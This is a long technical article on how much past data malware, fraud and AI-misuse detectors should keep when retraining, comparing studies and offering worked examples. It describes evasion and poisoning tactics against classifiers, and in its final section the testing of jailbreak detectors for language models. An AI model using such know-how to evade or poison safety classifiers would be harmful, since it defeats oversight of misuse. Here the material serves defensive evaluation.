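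The dates used to order past data can be unreliable. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared the timestamps that researchers use to order Android apps. Attackers can easily change the date inside an app's code, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. This date also reflects when malware was created, even if attackers are still distributing it, and industry contacts confirmed that old malware keeps circulating for years. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date when an app appeared on a market.

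The comparison is biased against growing windows if the dataset lists each file only once, under the date somebody first saw it. An old file that attackers send again three years later is then missing from the later test period, so the replay leaves out some of the attacks that a growing window is best at catching. An operator can avoid this by using its own logs, dating every submission by its arrival and keeping repeated submissions in the test data.

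### Scoring a whole period

A replay produces a result for every test period, and the operator needs some way to combine them. The first version of *TESSERACT*, from 2018, introduced a score called area under time. If $P_k$ is the performance in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods, the score is

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{P_k+P_{k+1}}{2}.$$

This is an average over time in which the first and last periods get half weight. The performance measure can be F1, the detection rate or any other metric between 0 and 1.

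An average can hide a short failure. A window with monthly detection rates of 90%, 90%, 30%, 90% and 90% has a score of 0.75, and so does one that catches 75% every month. The first is probably worse against attackers who notice the bad month and concentrate their misuse in it. Kan and colleagues suggest also computing the score over shorter periods. Drebin's score is 0.50 over four years, but 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39 in the individual years. Reporting the worst month alongside the average would also reveal short failures.

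Results also depend on the starting date. Chow and colleagues trained five Android detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for four different starting years. They call the variation in results temporal luck. On one dataset, the detector Drebin scored 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80. MalScan, which analyses how an app's functions call each other, scored 0.45, 0.42, 0.53 and 0.83. A researcher who tested only on the final year would have preferred MalScan, although Drebin scored at least 0.10 higher in each of the other three.

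They recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all starting years, which are 0.72 and 0.06 for Drebin and 0.56 and 0.16 for MalScan. For comparing two windows, it is more informative to subtract one's score from the other's on each date and see how much the differences vary, because variation that affects both windows alike cancels out. Chow and colleagues' figures for Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, illustrate this. DeepDrebin averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and much of its variation was shared with Drebin, since both scored poorly in 2017. Drebin's yearly scores minus DeepDrebin's are 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 and −0.02, which leaves the ranking uncertain, but less so than the standard deviations suggest.

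Weekly results aren't independent tests, however, because two growing windows one week apart contain almost the same examples, and a single unusual campaign can affect many weeks in a row. Seventy-four test weeks might contain only a handful of separate changes in attack methods.

### Making the comparison fair

The operator should compare detection rates at one low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. To set the threshold, the operator scores recent benign requests that the new version hasn't trained on and picks the value that 0.1% of them exceed. With 10,000 such requests, only about ten exceed it, and chance typically moves that number by three or so, so the actual false positive rate could easily be 0.07% for one window and 0.13% for another. The comparison is fairer if the operator sets each threshold afterwards, on the test week's benign requests, so that all the windows have exactly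 the same rate. No operator could have done this in advance, so it makes sense to report both results. Thresholds set afterwards show how well each version separates attacks from benign requests, while those set in advance show how well each version's threshold works on later requests.

A growing window contains more examples than a sliding window and covers more periods, but a simple comparison doesn't separate these two advantages. To separate them, the operator can train a third version on a random sample of the growing window, with as many attacks and as many benign requests as the sliding window has. If the full growing window performs better than this sample, the extra quantity helps. If the sample performs better than the sliding window, older examples are worth more than additional recent ones. The operator should repeat the draw a few times because the result depends on which examples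 are drawn.

The operator also needs to sort the attacks before counting how many each window catches. The shortest window covers the latest four labelled weeks. An attack is current if its method appears in those weeks, returning if the method appears only in older records, and new if it appears in no records. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 attacks.

| Type of attack | Number | Caught with sliding window | Caught with growing window |
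|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 900 | 828 (92%) | 810 (90%) |
| Returning | 40 | 8 (20%) | 34 (85%) |
| New | 60 | 18 (30%) | 18 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 854 (85%) | 862 (86%) |

The overall rates differ by less than one percentage point, but the rates for returning attacks differ by 65 points. An operator who looked only at the overall rates would probably choose the sliding window because it takes less compute to train.

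### Three Android detectors from 2013 to 2019

In 2023, Molina-Coronado and colleagues replayed seven years of Android apps without most of these controls. They trained Drebin and two other detectors on 2,400 apps from 2012, half of them malicious. The data from 2013 on contained 10 malicious and 100 benign apps per month. Every quarter, they retrained the detectors on either all the apps so far or only the latest 100, 1,000 or 2,000, then tested them on the next quarter's apps.

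Each score in the table is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign apps the detector correctly passed, so guessing would score 0.50. Before each retraining, Molina-Coronado and colleagues discarded benign apps until both classes were the same size. The last column is an estimate of how many apps were left for training once the sliding windows no longer contained any from 2012.

| Training data | Drebin | DroidDet | MaMaDroid | Average | Apps left after balancing |
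|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apps so far | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.80 | up to 4,000 |
| Last 2,000 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 360 |
| Last 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 180 |
| Last 100 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 18 |

The growing window's lead of 0.01 over the two longer sliding windows is too small to mean much. The test data contained only 840 malicious apps, so if the lead came entirely from malware, it would amount to about 17 apps per detector. It is more surprising that 180 recent apps did almost as well as up to 4,000 from the whole period. Either recent apps are much more useful than old ones, or these detectors gain little from apps beyond the first couple of hundred. A random sample of 180 apps from the whole history would have settled this, but the experiment didn't include one.

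The poor result for the last 100 apps is weak evidence about short windows in general. About one app in eleven was malicious, so this window contained nine malicious apps and, after balancing, nine benign ones. It also covered less than a month, although the detectors retrained only every three months. A company that sees thousands of attacks a week could train on a month of data and still have enough examples.

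Molina-Coronado and colleagues repeated the comparison with a drift detector that triggered retraining only when performance fell. Classifiers trained on the last 1,000 apps then averaged 0.78, and those trained on a growing window averaged 0.77. With a window of the last 100 apps, MaMaDroid was retrained only once in seven years and scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. The drift detector restarts its measurements after each retraining, so a classifier that performs badly from the start may never decline enough to trigger another retraining.

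These tests can't measure performance at a low false positive rate, because each quarter had only 300 benign apps and a single false alarm meant a rate of 0.33%. Molina-Coronado and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps a few recent apps from each group with similar behaviour, and it averaged 0.82.

### A test with a size-matched control

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) compares a growing window with both a recent window and a size-matched sample. It uses KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Researchers had run about 78,000 of them on real phones and 64,000 on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. For each app, 166 features describe what it declares before it runs, such as the permissions it requests, and 288 count the system calls it makes while running.

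The study trained seven types of classifier, from random forests to neural networks, on four kinds of training set: a single year, all years up to that one, a random sample from all those years about the size of the single-year set, and the latest three years. It then tested them on unaltered apps and on apps with features changed to mislead a classifier. To choose the changes, it trained a simple linear model on the same training set, found the features that would push that model's output furthest in the wrong direction, and altered a few of them. This changed an average of between four and five of the 166 declared features.

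Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered apps, followed by accuracy on altered ones, in percent.

| Training set | Apps (emulator, phone) | Declared features, emulator | Declared features, phone | System calls, emulator | System calls, phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | 2,220, 3,747 | 80.7, 49.8 | 86.1, 59.6 | 74.3, 72.8 | 78.2, 77.3 |
| All years so far | 23,746, 25,386 | 82.7, 56.3 | 87.4, 61.5 | 60.5, 57.2 | 69.3, 66.6 |
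| Size-matched sample | 3,668, 3,747 | 80.5, 53.9 | 86.5, 64.2 | 53.9, 49.1 | 65.1, 62.6 |
| Latest three years | 8,414, 12,646 | 80.7, 50.8 | 86.0, 53.0 | 63.4, 60.4 | 68.8, 67.5 |

With declared features and unaltered apps, the growing window beat the single year by 2.0 points on the emulator and 1.3 on phones. The size-matched sample did about as well as the single year (0.2 points worse on the emulator and 0.4 better on phones). Nearly all of the gain therefore came from having more apps, and the age of the apps made little difference.

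On altered apps, the older examples themselves seem to have helped. The growing window beat the latest three years by 5.5 and 8.5 points, and the size-matched sample beat them by 3.1 and 11.2 points with less than half as many apps. A classifier trained on a decade of varied apps may rely less on any small set of features, which would make it harder to mislead by changing four or five of them.

The single year did best on another measure, the share of correct predictions that the changes reversed, with 22% on the emulator and 18% on phones. The growing window (26% and 24%) again did better than the latest three years (30% and 28%). These figures don't fit the accuracies. On the emulator, the single-year classifiers lost 31 points of accuracy on altered apps, which is impossible if the changes reversed only 22% of their correct predictions. The averages probably cover different combinations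 of years or classifiers, so differences of a few points aren't very reliable.

With system calls, older apps appear to have reduced accuracy. The growing window was 13.8 points less accurate than the single year on the emulator and 8.9 points less on phones. The size-matched sample was even less accurate, so the extra apps in the growing window made up for only part of the loss from including older ones. Compared with the latest three years, the growing window was 2.9 points less accurate on the emulator and about equal on phones. One possible reason is that the same behaviour produces different system calls across Android versions, which would make counts from 2010 misleading in 2018.

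In its year-by-year results, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* reports that median accuracy in future years was consistently higher with the growing window than with a single year. This is hard to reconcile with the columns for system calls and suggests that the rows cover different years. The sample sizes on the emulator also suggest this, since the "size-matched" sample averages 3,668 apps and the single year averages 2,220.

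The altered apps are also only a rough stand-in for evasion. The study changed lists of features without building working apps from them, and its test set includes altered benign apps, which malware authors have no reason to make. About half of KronoDroid's apps are malicious, and the study reports accuracy instead of detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. The study is modest evidence for a growing window when an operator's features resemble permissions, but it gives operators who rely on runtime behaviour a reason to check old examples before keeping them.

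### Why other comparisons disagree

Some apparent differences between windows come from the threshold for raising an alarm. Galen and Steele (2021), in *The Effect of Training Set Timeframe on Future Performance*, sorted about 50,000 Windows programs by the date they were first seen and tested classifiers on seven successive groups of 5,000. They trained on the preceding 10,000 programs, the preceding 15,000, or all earlier ones. Classifiers trained on shorter histories tended to catch more malware, but a smaller share of their alarms were correct. For a random forest trained on all earlier programs, that share stayed at around 96% in all seven groups.

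Lowering the threshold on a single classifier produces the same trade-off, so this result alone doesn't show that either training set is better. Galen and Steele also measured the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate, which doesn't depend on the threshold. By this measure, the full history came last in three of the test groups but not in the others. However, the measure gives equal weight to false positive rates of 0.1% and 50%, and a security team could work with only the first. The mix of programs also changed when the dataset's collectors stopped gathering malware between January and July 2016, which could shift the balance between misses and false alarms in any window that included those months.

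Differences in label timing can be even more misleading. *Fast & Furious* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2022) compared monthly retraining on all past apps with methods that update after every app and start again from recent data when a drift detector such as ADWIN detects a change. The table shows the F1 scores for a random forest and a simple linear classifier.

| Method | Random forest, 2009–2014 apps | Linear, 2009–2014 apps | Random forest, 2016–2019 apps | Linear, 2016–2019 apps |
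|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing window, monthly | 80% | 73% | 11% | 9% |
| Recent data after ADWIN alarm | 84% | 89% | 75% | 74% |

On the newer apps, the growing window's detection rate fell from almost 70% in January 2017 to less than 5% in March 2019. The comparison overstates the benefit of discarding old data, however, because the methods received their labels at different times. Methods with a drift detector received each app's correct label immediately after classifying it, while the growing window received labels only at the end of the month. If a new malware family arrives in large numbers and disappears within weeks, a method that learns from the first few samples will catch most of the rest. A realistic label delay would remove much of that advantage.

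The features may also have contributed. Ceschin and colleagues described each app by the 100 most frequent terms in each of several categories, such as permissions and function names, and chose the terms anew at every retraining. In a growing window, a term enters the list only once it is common across the whole history, so the classifier may have been unable to recognise what was new. The detectors Chen and colleagues tested had 20,000 features, which leaves much more room for rare terms.

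The starting date affected these results too. When Ceschin and colleagues repeated the experiment from ten starting points, the growing window with a random forest beat all the other methods on the older apps, although it had lost to ADWIN in the original run. It remained far behind on the newer apps.

Continuous training also did well in *Identifying Suspicious URLs* (Ma, Saul and colleagues, 2009), an early study of malicious web addresses. Retraining every day on one day of addresses did worse than retraining on about two weeks of them, and an algorithm that updated itself as addresses arrived did best. Such an algorithm has no window, since each address shifts its weights slightly and later addresses can gradually undo the shift. Few operators have a live feed of labelled addresses like the one used in the study, which came from a large webmail provider.

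The best window also depends on the model. In *Benchmarking Android Malware Detection*, Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2025) trained models on the latest four, five or six batches of 5,000 Android apps. A random forest did about as well with four batches as with six. A large neural network that analyses the structure of an app's code improved with more data, but its training time rose from 13 to 20 hours. They didn't test a growing window, and lacked the resources to train the network on more than six batches. An operator should therefore run the replay with the model it intends to deploy, since testing a substitute that needs less computing could lead it to choose too short a window.

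The studies disagree about whether to keep old data, which isn't surprising given how much their designs differ. The results that favour short windows most strongly come from *Fast & Furious*, where labels arrived at different times, and from KronoDroid's system calls, where the averages are doubtful. In the fairer comparisons, the gaps between a long sliding window and a growing one were mostly small. None of the studies reports separate detection rates for returning attacks, and at least two dated files by their first appearance, which hides attacks that return unchanged.

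### Adding an attacker who reacts

In all of these replays, the same apps or web addresses arrive in the same order whichever window the operator tests. KronoDroid's altered apps come closest to an exception, because the alterations depend on the training set. But they change only how each app looks, not which malware arrives next.

Replaying data collected under a growing window therefore favours sliding windows. In the invented example above, if a sliding window attracted ten times as many returning attacks as the 40 on record, it would catch 926 of 1,360 attacks, or 68%, while the growing window's rate would stay at 86%. Running a new detector alongside the live one without letting it block anything has the same weakness, because attackers still react only to the live one.

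To include the reaction, the operator can simulate an attacker:

1. Group the stored attacks by method, note when each method first appeared, and leave out methods that no longer work.
2. Run a separate replay for each window, all with the same benign requests.
3. After each retraining, let the simulated attacker try a few examples of every method that existed by that date. The attacker sends most of the following week's attacks with whichever method gets through most often.
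4. Add those attacks to that window's own records, with the usual label delay, and retrain.

The attacker's examples should differ from those in the training data. Otherwise a classifier trained on a growing window could catch them by recognising exact copies, and the test wouldn't measure how well it detects new examples of an old method. The operator can split each method's examples in half at the start, one half for the records and the other for the attacker.

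Even then, this simulation is biased towards the growing window. The attacker can choose only from methods in the operator's records, and a growing window contains nearly all of them. The operator can correct for this by removing some methods from the records completely and releasing them during the replay as if they were new. The attacker should also be able to modify old methods, for example by rewording a jailbreak, or by blending samples that got through, as in the attack Sethi and Kantardzic describe.

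Nobody knows exactly how real attackers behave, so the operator should run the simulation with several kinds of attacker, mainly varying how many react at all, how many test requests they can send, and how long they wait before retrying a blocked method. Attackers who don't react can follow the recorded traffic. There is a strong argument for the growing window if it does better even when only 5% of attackers react. If it does better only when every attacker tries every old method each week, the operator can reasonably give more weight to the ordinary replay. Records from an earlier change of detector may help to narrow the range, since they show how soon old methods reappeared after a new version stopped blocking them.

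## Keeping part of the past

Several methods offer a middle ground between deleting all old examples and keeping them all unchanged, either by keeping a selection of old data or by reducing its influence. An operator can also change how often the classifier retrains, which works with any choice of training data.

| Method | What the operator does | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows by class | Keeps attacks for longer than benign inputs | Larger training sets | The classifier flags whatever looks old |
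| Windows by group | Keeps the newest few examples of each kind | Grouping every new input | Attackers vary their inputs and create many small groups |
| Replay | Updates the current model on new data plus a sample of old data | Storing old data | The sample contains too few rare attacks |
| Age weighting | Keeps everything but gives old examples less weight | As much storage and training as a growing window | Returning attacks fade along with obsolete ones |
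| Two models | Trains one on recent data and one on a long history | Running both | False positives from both add up |
| Drift-triggered retraining | Retrains only after performance drops | Labels for measuring performance | Attackers can exploit a gap until the test reacts |

### Windows by class

Separate windows suit payment fraud because genuine payments are plentiful and frauds are scarce. *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, 2015) compared three approaches on 2.2 million online card payments from 2012 and 2013, divided into 422 daily batches. An average day had about 5,200 payments, and at most about 20 were fraudulent.

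- **Static:** train one model on a few days of payments and keep using it.
- **Update:** train a new model every day on all payments from the latest few days, which is a sliding window.
- **Propagate and forget:** train a new model every day on the genuine payments from the latest few days and on all past frauds. Once the training set reaches a maximum size, drop the oldest frauds.

Suppose the window for genuine payments is two days long. An ordinary two-day window contains 10,400 genuine payments and about 40 frauds. After 200 days of propagate and forget, the training set contains the same number of genuine payments but about 4,000 frauds.

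The static model often lost performance over time. The other two approaches can adapt, but a sliding window has to cover several days to contain enough frauds, and propagate and forget needs larger training sets that take longer to process. The comparison ignored label delay, so it makes daily retraining look better than it would be in practice.

Dal Pozzolo kept old frauds because there were too few new ones, not because fraudsters might return to old methods. The thesis also tests a type of decision tree that works better with rare classes, so old frauds no longer need to be kept. An operator with plenty of recent attacks may still need old ones in case attackers return to those methods.

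Unequal windows also distort the classifier's probabilities. In the example, frauds make up 28% of the training data but at most 0.4% of live payments. Correcting for this difference with Bayes' rule lowers a predicted fraud probability of 50% to about 1%.

### Windows by group

A few large campaigns can fill a training set with near-copies. To prevent this, Molina-Coronado and colleagues gave each kind of app behaviour its own short window:

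1. Describe each app by its pattern of system-function calls, as in their analysis of repeated behaviour.
2. Take the apps in date order. Add each one to the nearest group if it is close enough to that group's first app, and otherwise start a new group.
3. Keep only the newest $k$ apps in each group. They set $k$ to the average group size in the first year of data, which was two.
4. Sort new apps the same way, and let each one replace the oldest app in a full group.
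5. Have people label the first app of each group, starting with the groups furthest from all others, until the labelling budget runs out. The remaining apps in a group get the same label.
6. Retrain on the labelled groups and the apps used in the previous retraining.

A group that has had no new members for three years keeps its two examples, whereas a sliding window would have dropped them.

With labels for 70% of new apps, three detectors averaged 0.82, compared with 0.80 for a growing window with labels for every app. Only MaMaDroid improved, from 0.74 to 0.82. Drebin scored 0.88 with both methods, and DroidDet fell from 0.79 to 0.78. The main benefit was therefore less labelling, since the average was still 0.80 with labels for 45% of new apps and 0.78 with 15%, or about 50 apps a quarter.

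Changing the distance limit in step 2 made almost no difference, even when Molina-Coronado and colleagues set it to zero, so that only apps with identical call frequencies shared a group. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing duplicates, which is simpler than grouping.

Only 0.05% of the apps got a wrong label from their group, but nobody was trying to exploit the method. An attacker could build malware whose system calls closely match a known benign app's, and it would enter the training data as benign without review. Attackers could also add random calls to each copy of their malware, which would put every copy in its own group and use up the labelling budget. An operator can limit both problems by checking random members of each group and capping the number of new groups from any one source.

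### Fine-tuning and replay

Retraining a large neural network from scratch is expensive, so operators often fine-tune it instead, which means training the previous version further on new data. If they use only recent data, the effect is much like that of a sliding window, because training changes the parameters to reduce errors on the new examples and nothing prevents those changes from increasing errors on old ones.

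Suppose, for example, that a model has a single parameter, and each update moves it 30% of the way towards the value that best fits the latest batch. The original value retains 70% of its influence after one update and only 3% after ten. In a neural network the loss is less even, because new examples may barely affect the parameters that recognise some old attacks. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

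Sanders and Harang (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, measured forgetting in a neural network that detects Windows malware. They trained the network on five months of files, about four million per month, then fine-tuned it on each of the next four months in turn. The final version did worse on the older months than a network trained from scratch on all nine months.

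Replay reduced the loss most. At each update, they mixed four million old files with the month's four million new ones. This doubled the computation needed for fine-tuning, but each pass through the data covered only 8 million files, compared with 36 million for full retraining. Replay worked much less well when they kept the total at four million, because old files then displaced new ones. The best results came from combining replay with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to parameters that were important for earlier data. Together, the two methods nearly matched full retraining.

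*On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* examined how much past data to replay. It updated a neural network every month on Windows files from 2018 and varied the share of stored data in each update.

| Share of old data replayed | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

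Replaying even 1% of the old files helped, although by December that was only about 6,500 old files for 100,000 new ones. Replaying 20% halved the training effort compared with using everything, but gained only about three-fifths of the possible improvement. The study also tested 11 standard methods for preventing forgetting, most of them developed for images, and none helped much with separating malware from benign files.

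Rahman and colleagues tried to choose the replayed examples better. Malware families come and go quickly in the same 2018 data. Of the 913 families present in January, only 551 appeared in February, along with 425 new ones. Their method, MADAR, divides the places for old examples between benign files and malware, then divides the malware places among families. Within each family, half the places go to typical files and half to outliers. An algorithm identifies a file as an outlier if it takes few random splits to separate it from the rest.

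The table compares random selection with the version of MADAR that gives each family places in proportion to its size. The figures are mean accuracy in percent.

| Old examples replayed | Windows, random | Windows, MADAR | Android, random | Android, MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| 1,000 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 95.3 | 95.8 |
| 10,000 | 94.1 | 94.7 | 96.4 | 96.6 |
| 200,000 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
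| All | 96.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, replaying some old data mattered more than how they chose it. With room for 10,000 old samples, random selection gained 1.0 point on Windows files and 2.0 points on Android apps. Their selection method, MADAR, added another 0.6 and 0.2 points.

Keeping outliers is risky if attackers can influence the training data. MADAR treats about a tenth of each family as outliers but gives them half the places, so in a large family an outlier is about nine times as likely to be kept as a typical file. An attacker who wants a poisoned example to be kept would therefore make it unusual. Reviewers should check outliers before the operator stores them long-term.

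These accuracies also depend on an assumption about which malware will appear. After each update, Rahman and colleagues tested the model on files from every period so far and gave each period equal weight. Equal weighting overstates the value of replay if old malware never returns, but probably understates it if attackers look for whatever the latest version misses.

### Replay when storage is restricted

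Some operators aren't allowed to keep old data. In *Assessment of catastrophic forgetting in continual credit card fraud detection*, Lebichot, Siblini and colleagues (2024) point out that data-protection law limits how long companies can store payment records. They therefore consider replaying real payments unworkable in a live system, but they still tested it on 50 million online payments over five months, with a seven-day label delay. The table shows the share of each day's 100 highest-risk alerts that were correct and how long each method took to process the whole period.

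| Daily update | Correct alerts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | – |
| Retrain on the latest 61 days | 22.6% | 182 min |
| Fine-tune on new data | 23.0% | 19 min |
| Fine-tune with real replay | 23.4% | 20 min |
| Fine-tune with synthetic replay | 24.0% | 23 min |
| Fine-tune the last layer only | 25.0% | 18 min |
| Ten networks, last layer only | 25.4% | 89 min |
| Ten networks, trained to make different errors | 26.2% | 126 min |

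Synthetic replay uses artificial payments generated by a second network that has learned to imitate old payments. It did slightly better than real replay here, but a generator may not reproduce rare frauds accurately.

Lebichot and colleagues measured forgetting by testing later versions of each model on data from earlier days and comparing the results with the model's performance when the labels for those days had just arrived. Both kinds of replay preserved performance better than plain fine-tuning or the ten networks trained to make different errors. They recommended a version of the ten networks in which only the last layer was trainable, because it combined high precision with little forgetting. The test covered only 70 days, so it could not show whether any method would detect a fraud that returns every Christmas.

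A more recent method, *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026), stores no old examples. It fine-tunes a network on new data, then blends its parameters with those of the previous version. Each layer gets its own mix, and the layers that changed most stay closest to their old values. For sorting malware into families, this beat 11 other methods, with a mean accuracy of 66.3% on Windows files, but full retraining reached 88.5%.

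It did better at separating malware from benign files, with 93.6% on Windows and 97.0% on Android. The Windows figure is only half a percentage point above what Rahman and colleagues measured for fine-tuning without replay, though they used a different network. Blending also makes poisoning harder to undo, because the operator has no stored data to rebuild a clean model from.

### Age weighting

An operator who can keep everything may prefer to reduce the weight of old examples gradually. With a half-life of $h$ weeks, an example that is $a$ weeks old gets the weight $2^{-a/h}$. If $q=2^{-1/h}$ is the factor by which weights shrink each week, and each week supplies the same number of examples, the effective sample size is

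$$\frac{1+q}{1-q}\ \text{weeks of data}.$$

For a half-life of four weeks, that is about 11.6 weeks. A sliding window of this length also has the same average data age as the weighted data. Age weighting with a four-week half-life therefore resembles a 12-week sliding window, except that an eighth of the total weight goes to examples at least 12 weeks old.

In the earlier rotation of four methods, each method returns after 18 weeks. Suppose the operator has 100 examples of a returning method from each of the six weeks when attackers last used it. These 600 examples are now 18 to 23 weeks old and together count for about as much as 18 new ones. That may be enough if no recent benign inputs look similar, but if many do, they will outweigh the old attacks.

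Age weighting suits gradual changes in what a feature means, because new examples progressively outweigh old ones. In case old attacks return, the operator can give attacks a longer half-life than benign inputs or set a minimum weight for reviewed attacks.

### Two models with different memories

The operator can train one model on the last four weeks and another on a long history, instead of compromising on a single window. Earlier work combined classifiers trained on different windows, and Lebichot (2021) later combined a sliding window with step-by-step updates for payment fraud.

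Averaging the two scores can miss a returning attack. If the long-memory model gives the attack 0.95 and the short-memory model gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5, so a service that blocks only scores above 0.9 lets it through. Blocking an input when either model flags it would catch this attack, but each model may then need a false positive rate of 0.05% to keep the total below 0.1%.

Each model also needs enough data of its own. Sanders and Harang averaged the predictions of separate networks, each trained on a single month, and this performed much worse than one network fine-tuned month by month.

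The two models can also differ in how quickly their labels arrive. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) notes that investigators quickly label a small number of alerts, while labels for most payments come days later. In his thesis, Dal Pozzolo trains separate classifiers on the two sets and combines them, so that the many delayed labels don't outweigh the few recent ones.

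### Retraining only when performance drops

The Page–Hinkley test, which dates from the 1950s, tells an operator when to retrain, but not on which data. Molina-Coronado and colleagues applied it to each quarter's score $A_n$, which gives equal weight to malware and benign apps. The test keeps a running total

$$C_n=\min\left(0,\;C_{n-1}+A_n-\bar A_{n-1}\right),$$

where $\bar A_{n-1}$ is the mean of all earlier scores since the last retraining. The total starts at zero, and the operator retrains when it falls below $-0.02$. Suppose the scores are 0.85, 0.86, 0.84 and 0.83. The third score is 0.015 below the earlier mean, so the total is $-0.015$. The fourth is 0.02 below the new mean, which brings the total to $-0.035$ and triggers retraining.

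With a growing window, the test led to seven or eight retrainings per detector over seven years, instead of 28 with a quarterly schedule. The average loss in performance was 2.3%. Combining the test with the windows by group gave an average score of 0.81, compared with 0.82 for quarterly retraining on the same kind of data.

The test may not have triggered retraining at good moments. Each quarter had only 30 malicious apps, so missing two more than usual lowered the score by 0.033, enough to trigger retraining. Chance alone could easily cause a change of that size. A yearly schedule would have required about as many retrainings, but Molina-Coronado and colleagues didn't test one.

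The test saves computing time, but the operator still has to label enough inputs every quarter to measure performance. When attacks are rare, the labelled sample has to be large or include extra attacks from other sources, such as user reports. The operator should also run the test separately on each important attack type, because a returning method that makes up 2% of attacks can lower the overall detection rate by at most two percentage points.

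### Dividing 10,000 training places

Suppose the company with the weekly detector can train on at most 10,000 examples. In the past four weeks, reviewers have labelled 200,000 benign requests and 2,000 attacks. The archive contains another 20,000 attacks from 50 older families, which are groups of attacks that use similar methods. None of these families has appeared in the past four weeks. The company has already removed attacks that no longer work and corrected outdated labels.

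A random sample from the whole history would contain only about 100 attacks if 1% of requests were malicious. MADAR matches each class's places to its share of the dataset, which would also give attacks only 100 places here. A more useful starting point is:

| Group | Available | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Recent benign requests | 200,000 | 6,000 |
| Recent attacks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Older attack families | 20,000 | 2,000 |

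Benign requests get the most places because they are more varied and a low false positive rate depends on them. All the recent attacks fit. The company then has to divide the last 2,000 places among the 50 older families. It could divide them equally, in proportion to each family's size, or by first giving each family 20 places and then dividing the other 1,000 in proportion to size.

| Examples of the family in the archive | Proportional | Equal | Minimum of 20 |
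|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 520 |
| 400 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Rahman and colleagues found that choosing examples from each malware family in proportion to its size worked better for separating malware from benign files than choosing the same number from every family. Their data had about 2,900 families, so with room for 5,000 malware examples, equal division would give each family fewer than two. Their test also rewarded accuracy on common families. An attacker who looks for gaps may choose a family because it is rare in the training data, which is a reason to guarantee every family a minimum number of examples. Within each family, the company can choose half typical examples and half unusual ones, all with reviewed labels.

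Attacks now make up 40% of the training set but only 1% of live traffic, and half of the attacks in the training set come from families that aren't currently active. The Bayes correction assumes that each class looks the same in training and in live traffic, so it would be unreliable here. The company should instead set the blocking threshold on recent benign requests that it left out of training.

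It can then replay past data with the places divided differently, moving 500 at a time. If the detector wrongly flags customers with old software, some of the benign places should go to older requests. If the detector still catches unseen examples of the older families when those families have only 1,500 places, the other 500 can go to recent benign requests.

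## Choosing data for detectors of AI misuse

Dividing up stored examples makes sense only if the company is allowed to keep them and has no better source of training data. AI developers also train classifiers on artificial attacks, and some classifiers work from a written policy instead of past examples. Piet and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of retraining on stored prompts, using jailbreaks from 2023.

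### Retraining on everything so far

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on the first month of their data, which people had labelled. Each week after that, the current version of the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next version on all the data so far. They compared this detector with one that received human labels every week and one that they never retrained. The table shows detection rates over the remaining nine months.

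| Detector | At a 1% false positive rate | At a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

In the final month, the detector that was never retrained caught 94.5% of jailbreaks at the lower false positive rate, while the one retrained on its own labels caught 99.7%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly gave the same result. In malware detection, by contrast, wrong pseudo-labels have ruined whole systems.

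Piet and colleagues attribute the success to slow drift, which kept the detector's labels almost identical to the human ones. Repetition in their dataset probably helped too. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 74 prompts, so each prompt appears about 40 times on average, usually with a different harmful request attached. A detector that has learned a prompt from its first few appearances can probably label most of the later ones correctly. The other 900 or so jailbreaks, which people had posted on forums and prompt-sharing sites, are more varied.

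### Where self-labelling failed

The detector needed a good amount of human-labelled data before its first version. The next table shows its detection rates, at a false positive rate of 0.3%, for different amounts of this data.

| Detector | One week of initial labels | One month of initial labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 95.5% | 96.9% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
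| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 97.3% | 99.8% |

With only one week of human labels, the self-labelled detector couldn't reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. It also needed frequent updates. When Piet and colleagues retrained it monthly after that first week, it caught 95.6%, about the same as the version they never retrained. A detector retrained monthly with human labels still caught 99.8%.

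They also tried to save computing time by training only on the prompts about which the detector was least certain. Keeping the most uncertain half cut the detection rate from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false positive rate, and keeping the most uncertain tenth cut it to 96.8%. Uncertain examples are often the most useful ones when people label them, but a detector that labels its own training data is most likely to mislabel them. Dropping the easy examples also removes the correct labels that would have outweighed those mistakes. This result doesn't show what happens when an operator drops the oldest half of the prompts.

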